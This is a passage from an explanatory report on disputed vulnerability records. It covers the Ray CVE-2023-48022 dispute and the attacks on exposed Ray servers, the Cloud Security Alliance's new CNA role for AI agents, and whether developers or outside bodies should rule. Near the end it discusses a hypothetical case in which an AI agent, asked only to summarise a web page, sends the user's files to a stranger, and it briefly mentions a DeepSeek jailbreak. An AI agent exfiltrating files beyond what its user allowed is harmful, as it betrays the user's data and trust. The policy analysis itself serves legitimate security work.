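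The record, MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), is tagged "disputed" and summarises Anyscale's objection. The US National Vulnerability Database's entry, *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, displays "Disputed" above the description. Despite the tag, CISA gave the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and added that attackers could automate the exploit and gain total control. Those are two of the four answers that now determine federal deadlines. GitHub's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), repeats Anyscale's objection but still rates the flaw critical.

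AVID (2026) also repeats the objection but, as with its other imported records, explains only why the product belongs in an AI database.

Attackers started using the flaw in September 2023, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*, which was about two months before it had an ID. In 2024 the security company Oligo reported attacks, which it named ShadowRay. It told TechTarget that it had seen the same attackers and techniques in several environments and that many machines were vulnerable. In a later campaign, reported in 2025, attackers used the flaw to build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, that spread by itself. Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* gives the number of exposed Ray servers as more than 230,000. That figure suggests that many people were running Ray in the way Anyscale had told them not to, though the exposed servers weren't necessarily hijacked.

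Anyscale fixed Bishop Fox's other two findings in version 2.8.1, released on 1 December 2023, and updated its documentation to warn users about exposing Ray. It added the missing check only much later. According to MITRE's record, updated in December 2025, customers with version 2.52.0 or later "can choose" to require a token, a secret that a user must supply before Ray accepts a job. Anyscale could therefore add protection without conceding that the earlier design was a vulnerability. The ID may have contributed to the change, but two waves of attacks probably mattered at least as much.

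The August 2026 guidance on insecure defaults came too late for the original decision, but its clause on direct exploitation supports Bishop Fox, and its exception for well-documented, widely known defaults supports Anyscale. The case for applying that exception to the 2023 versions looks weak, because Anyscale updated its warnings after Bishop Fox published and a great many users apparently missed or ignored the warnings. MITRE seems to have been right to assign an ID and record the objection.

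### AI disputes in 2026 and the Cloud Security Alliance

No intermediary appears to have publicly overruled a named AI developer through the CVE procedure in 2026. The Board's anonymous January case is the closest in form, but it is unclear from the minutes whether the product used AI. AVID's 2026 entry on Ray names the developer, but AVID only added a record to a dispute already more than two years old.

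The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, is a new CNA with an interest in AI agents, but it seems unlikely to produce such rulings soon. Its initial scope covers only vulnerabilities in its own software tools, so it can't yet assign an ID to another company's agent. TechInformed's *CSA pulls AI agents into cyber controls* calls this scope narrow. The Alliance announced on 29 April that the CVE Program had authorised it as a CNA. Its announcement, *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), presents this as part of the work of its AI security arm, the CSAI Foundation. The Alliance doesn't appear to have published any IDs.

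The foundation plans to work with existing CNAs on how to coordinate vulnerabilities in agents. To assign IDs for other companies' agents, the Alliance would need the programme to approve a wider scope. Even then, a research CNA should normally leave a product to any CNA with a more specific scope. The Alliance would therefore be most useful for agents whose developers aren't CNAs, and the large AI companies would keep their right of first refusal.

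### What an intermediary can do to an unwilling developer

No intermediary can compel a developer to fix a flaw. Each has a different way of applying pressure:

| Means | Who uses it | How it puts pressure on a developer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE ID | CNAs, including MITRE | Customers' scanners can flag the product, and federal agencies may face a deadline | Users of a hosted service usually have nothing to install |
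| Public warning | CERT/CC | Customers and journalists learn of the flaw and may ask about it | Scanners may miss it if it has no CVE ID |
| Payment | 0DIN and huntr | Finders have a reason to look for more flaws in the product | The developer loses nothing by ignoring the report |
| Database entry | AVID and MITRE ATLAS | Customers can use the evidence when they choose or test a product | Somebody has to look for it |

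A CVE ID probably gives an intermediary the most leverage, because it reaches customers who have never heard of the dispute. Those customers can then demand a fix, change their settings or stop using the product. The "disputed" tag may reduce that pressure if a busy security team takes it to mean "safe to ignore". Beardsley advises teams to find out what the parties disagree about, which is practical when there are only a hundred or so disputed records a year.

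A CVE ID may matter slightly less to US agencies than it used to. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, reports that a CISA directive now describes the CVE list as incomplete and tells agencies to deal with the gaps as well. Agencies still have to learn about a flaw, and a warning or database entry could help. The directive doesn't apply to the developers who supply the agencies.

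CERT/CC can publish a warning while the developer still disagrees, as it did with DeepSeek over a jailbreak. A payment puts the least direct pressure on a developer, but it may be the reason the finding exists. Even huntr could overrule a maintainer only on the report and its CVE ID, and the maintainer could still leave the code unchanged.

### Whose judgement should count?

Developers know things about their products that outsiders have to guess. A finder may see an agent send a file to a new address without knowing that a later check would have stopped the transfer. In (C), only the developer may be able to establish whether the agent misread a permission or never received one. Outsiders can also get technical details wrong. CISA's part of the Ray record classifies the flaw as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes one server send requests to another, but that was a separate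 Bishop Fox finding. Bishop Fox had swapped the two IDs and corrected the mistake in December 2023, so CISA's label may be left over from that mix-up.

A bad ID also wastes people's time. Stenberg points out that each CVE for curl creates work for security teams around the world, while the project that published it hardly notices. He concludes that a CNA shouldn't raise the alarm about theoretical problems. A developer has some reason to be careful because its users complain to it about false alarms, but an outside database may have less. Johansson (2025), in *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq*, discussed seven doubtful IDs for two open-source networking programs with Art Manion, a CVE Board member. Manion had asked the database VulDB to mark three of them as disputed. As AI produces more reports that are plausible but mistaken, knowledge of the software's design will become more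 valuable.

The argument for an outside ruling is that developers have a stake in the answer. A developer that calls a behaviour intended avoids having to fix it, an embarrassing record and possibly paying a bounty. The claim may be sincere and still irrelevant. Anyscale knew better than anyone how it meant people to use Ray, but it had no special authority on how they actually used it, and attackers stole computing power and data from those users.

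An outside judge also needs evidence. The CVE rules do not explicitly let a Root demand a developer's private data, whereas the independent panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed could have asked for it. A Root can often install and test the disputed version of ordinary software, but the developer of a hosted model may have changed the system since the report, and only the developer knows exactly what was running. An outside ruling on a closed AI system could therefore depend heavily on information from one party to the dispute.

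Many disagreements are about facts that the developer can check, so it makes sense for the developer to decide first. It makes less sense for it to make the final decision about what users may reasonably expect, and the CVE Program's appeals at least allow somebody else to decide that. The process is weakest at the start of a private dispute, when the finder has to persuade the organisation that has just refused. Written reasons would help the finder at least see which fact or expectation to contest. In January, the Board broadly agreed that clearer documentation of such decisions would probably prevent misunderstandings.

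In (C), the developer can show that the user had given the agent access to the files. But the user only asked for a summary of a web page, and a Root can judge as well as the developer can whether that permitted the agent to send the files to a stranger.
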